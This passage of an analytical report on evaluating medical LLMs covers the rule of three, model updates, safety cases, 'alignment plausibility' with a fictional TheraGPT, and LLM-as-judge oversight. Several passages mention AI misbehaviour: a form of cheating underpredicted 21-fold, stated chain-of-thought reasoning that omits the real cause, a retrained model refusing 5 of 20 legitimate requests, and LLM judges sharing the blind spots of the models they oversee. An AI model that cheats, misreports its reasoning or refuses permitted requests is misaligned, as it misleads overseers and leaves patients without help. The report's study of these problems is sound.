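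It also matters whether a developer counts those patients in total or by type of drug, as the Utah prescription pilot illustrates. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, describes a plan in which physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals before they go to the pharmacy, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. Fortune (2026) reports a stricter version, in which physicians check the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. The programme covers about 190 drugs, so a total of 250 patients could leave many drugs with only one or two renewals checked beforehand, or none.

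Monitoring has to continue for as long as people use the system. No hospital can pay doctors to read every answer, so many hospitals will use a second LLM as a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that such judges often agree fairly well with experts but are much more reliable on some tasks than on others. A judge may also share the faults of the model it is checking. Hospitals should therefore have clinicians read a random sample of answers, including ones the judge approved.

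*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a system's suspension or retirement, such as safety incidents or repeated overrides by staff. This is sound advice, but there is little evidence about how well hospitals follow it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI after its release, found few direct studies of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

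### How many patients without harm are enough?

A system can be unsafe even if nobody comes to harm in a study of it. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warned surgeons against assuming otherwise and recommended the rule of three. If none of *n* patients has a given adverse event, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

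The rule follows from asking how high the true rate could be before a study with no events became implausible. If each patient independently has a chance *p* of coming to harm, the chance that one patient escapes is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* escape is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

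$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln(0.05) \approx -3$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The approximation is good for more than about 30 patients. For 100 patients, the exact answer is 2.95%, compared with 3% from the approximation. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) notes that the rule uses a one-sided limit. The upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval would be about 3.7/*n*.

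The rule makes it easy to compare what different studies have ruled out:

| Evidence | Number without the event | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE conversations that a supervisor had to stop | 100 patients | 3% |
| Fabrications in a manual check of Scout's answers | 187 claims | 1.6% |
| Patients harmed after Kenyan clinicians adopted bad advice in 2024 | About 68 patients | 4.4% |
| Serious events attributed to AI Consult in the Kenyan trial | 4,693 patients | 0.064%, or 1 in 1,560 |
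| Needed to rule out a harm in 1 in 20,000 patients | 60,000 patients | 0.005% |

The third row uses 68 because about 115 of the 1,469 visits (7.8%) involved bad advice, and clinicians adopted it in 59% of those. None of those patients came to harm, which is reassuring, but the true rate of injury from such mistakes could still be as high as one in 23.

The limit for the Kenyan trial is probably too optimistic. The rule assumes that patients are independent, but only 52 clinical officers saw all 4,693 of them, and an officer who trusts the software too much could harm several. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of patients by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of patients per officer (about 90 here) and *ρ* measures how similar the outcomes of one officer's patients are. With an invented but modest *ρ* of 0.01, the trial provides as much information as about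 2,480 independent patients would, and the limit rises to about 1 in 830. The trial also excluded people who needed emergency care, and its reviewers may have missed harms caused by the software leaving something out.

A severe harm in just one patient in 20,000 could cancel AI Consult's whole estimated benefit. Ruling out a rate that high takes about 60,000 patients without a single such event. Even a system with a true rate of one in 100,000 would have a 45% chance of failing that test. Investigators should therefore plan for one event. The upper limit on the rate would then be about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of patients, so they would need roughly 95,000 patients.

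### What survives a model update

The Kenyan trial took 12 weeks to enrol its patients. At that pace, the clinics would need about three years to treat 60,000 people with the software, and the developer would almost certainly have replaced the model by then.

The rule of three applies only to the system that the patients used, so an update can invalidate the evidence. A new version may respond differently even to messages that the old one handled safely. AMIE ran on two models, one after the other, so each was used with only about 50 patients, which raises the upper limit from 3% to about 6%.

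AI Consult has changed too. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) explains that the first version, from February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. The second version, from January 2025, gives advice without being asked, and the later trial tested that version. The 7.8% rate of harmful advice from 2024 is therefore weak evidence about the software in the trial.

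*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes one response, a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues for trials that permit updates to the model under agreed rules and monitor the system throughout. This would keep the results from going out of date before they were published. But the results would be an average across several versions, which could hide a dangerous version that ran for only a month.

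Investigators can save more of the old evidence if they break the rate of harm into parts:

$$\text{harm per patient} = \text{rate of dangerous advice} \times \text{share acted on} \times \text{share of those that injure}$$

An update directly changes the rate of dangerous advice. The other two numbers depend more on the patients and staff, so they may carry over, unless the new version makes different kinds of mistakes or presents them more persuasively. Limits built into the surrounding software carry over best. For example, if the software gives a chatbot no means of renewing an injectable drug, updating the model won't add one.

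Developers can measure a new model's rate of dangerous advice without exposing anyone to it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did something similar for general misbehaviour. Researchers took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted the bad replies to predict how often the model would misbehave, then checked those predictions against its behaviour in real use after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

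When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Its estimates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change from the previous model worked about as well overall. The method's worst prediction was that a form of cheating would occur in 1.7 replies per 100,000, when the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors arose because the test did not fully reproduce the conditions of real use, such as the tools available to the model, and engineers may be able to correct that.

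A hospital could adapt this method by having each new version answer last month's questions and asking clinicians to read the answers that changed. A good result followed by a short supervised period would probably be enough for note-drafting or record searches, but not for unsupervised triage. If the prediction were 21 times too low, the actual rate of dangerous replies would be about one in 950 instead of the expected one in 20,000. The method also tests one reply at a time, so it would miss harm that builds up over months.

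### Three ways to argue that a system is safe

A safety case is the natural place to bring such evidence together. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that one NHS hospital trust silently ran software that reads chest X-rays, then used the results in preparing the safety case that NHS rules require.

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding explanations to these documents. For example, the hazard log might record which features a model relies on most, and later checks could show whether they had changed. This would suit Gigiu's simulated example, a model that predicts sepsis from blood tests. It is less convincing for LLMs. The suggested evidence for them includes summaries of a model's chain of thought, but a model's stated reasoning can omit the main cause of its answer. The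 paper reports no test of whether the additions would improve safety.

Williams and colleagues, writing about health care, borrow three forms of safety case from earlier work on advanced AI. The developer can argue that the system cannot cause a particular harm, that outside controls prevent it from doing so, or that people can trust it not to even though it could.

The right form of argument depends on how the tool is used. A developer could argue that a tool with no connection to the pharmacy is incapable of ordering a fatal dose. For a note-drafting product, the argument is that the doctor's checking prevents harm, so it is only as strong as that checking. Neither argument works for the chatbot that answers the man with chest pain at home, because it can give him fatal advice and nobody checks its replies before he reads them. Software could screen the replies, but it would also need testing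 and could miss harms that build up slowly. The remaining argument is that the chatbot can be trusted, which Williams and colleagues accept is the one the field is least able to make.

### Alignment plausibility and the fictional TheraGPT

Williams and colleagues propose that developers of medical AI show "alignment plausibility". When a company applies to sell a health product, regulators usually want to know why it should work as well as whether it did. The maker of a cuffless blood-pressure monitor, for instance, may show how its light signal tracks blood flow. This biological plausibility makes a good trial result less likely to be a coincidence. Alignment plausibility would play the same role for an AI system's behaviour. The developer would have to show that the system's stated values, training and oversight are all consistent with good outcomes for patients.

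The standard would apply to a whole product used by a stated group for a stated purpose, not to the underlying model alone. Developers would choose their own measures, but regulators could set minimum expectations and raise them as the science improved.

Williams and colleagues illustrate the idea with TheraGPT, an imaginary therapy chatbot. Its safety case has one claim about values, one about training and one about oversight. Each claim divides into smaller ones, which the developer has to support with evidence. If oversight detects a problem, the developer must revise the values or the training.

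The woman who keeps seeking reassurance about infection can serve as an example, with invented details. For the claim about values, TheraGPT's developer would produce a document, written with therapists and patients, saying that the chatbot should not keep reassuring someone whose reassurance-seeking is part of the illness. For training, the developer would show that TheraGPT follows this rule with fears that never appeared in the training examples. For oversight, it would track whether users return to the same fear increasingly often, and have a clinician review those who do. If many of them were getting worse, the developer might find that the rule was too vague or that the training had not worked.

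This is a clear improvement on counting bad messages, because it covers the period over which the harm develops. But Williams and colleagues go too far in claiming that the three parts together are sufficient to show that TheraGPT can be trusted to benefit its users and not harm them.

Good values do not make a treatment effective. Suppose TheraGPT behaves exactly as its developer intended, but the exercises it teaches don't help people with severe depression. Its users would stay ill, and some might put off seeing a therapist who could help. Williams and colleagues do ask for evidence that the system conforms to its values in practice, but a system can do that without making patients better. Oversight might eventually reveal that people were not recovering, but a trial could have shown this before release. Their drug analogy supports this objection, since a plausible mechanism strengthens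 a drug's trial results but doesn't replace them.

The three claims can also fail together. Developers increasingly use one LLM to judge another's answers during training, and Williams and colleagues worry that LLMs may end up supervising their own alignment. If the developer uses a similar LLM for oversight, a blind spot shared by both models could distort the training and then keep oversight from detecting the problem. Having outside clinicians read a sample of conversations would make the third claim somewhat less dependent on the second.

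Some dangers are unrelated to a model's values. During Scout's security review, Duke's specialists found that an early version relied on another system to decide which records each user could open. A therapy chatbot with a similar weakness might show one patient what another had told it, however well its developer had aligned it. A complete safety case would therefore need trial results and an ordinary analysis of software hazards as well as the three claims.

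Williams and colleagues acknowledge that regulators can check a claim about blood flow against a mature body of physiology, but that the equivalent science for alignment "does not yet exist at comparable depth". They consider this a reason to adopt the standard now, because developers will have more incentive to build the missing tests if regulators ask for them. That is reasonable for disclosure, and regulators could already require developers of therapy chatbots to publish their values, training goals and monitoring plans. But treating the resulting document as proof of safety would be risky, because nobody yet knows how to tell whether an argument about training is sound or just well written.

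### A test for each of the four demands

Each of the four demands can become a criterion that a system could meet or fail. Wherever possible, the criteria below measure effects on patients and users, because a developer could otherwise satisfy a demand for interpretability or explanation without preventing any errors. Regulators would still have to set the exact thresholds for each use before seeing the results.

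| Demand | Measurable criterion | Best present result | Where to require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Outcomes no worse than existing care by a margin set in advance, and an upper limit on severe harm | AI Consult: no serious event attributed to it among 4,693 patients | Every clinical use, with all the stages for prescribing or advising patients without review |
| Alignment | Dangerous advice no more common when patients insist, plead or play down symptoms, including in illnesses absent from training | Retrained GPT-4o-mini: refused 100 of 100 misleading requests, but also 5 of 20 legitimate ones | Systems that advise patients directly, with long follow-up for mental health |
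| Interpretability | An internal monitor catches dangerous errors that the best check of the text misses, with no more false alarms | Small gains over a strong text-based detector (0.004 to 0.039 in AUROC) | No use as a condition of release yet, but developers should use it to investigate serious failures |
| Explainability | Users reject more wrong advice with the explanation than without it, in a randomized comparison | Clear gain on a law school test, but none yet in comparable medical studies | Uses that depend on a clinician's check, starting with links to the patient's record or a guideline |
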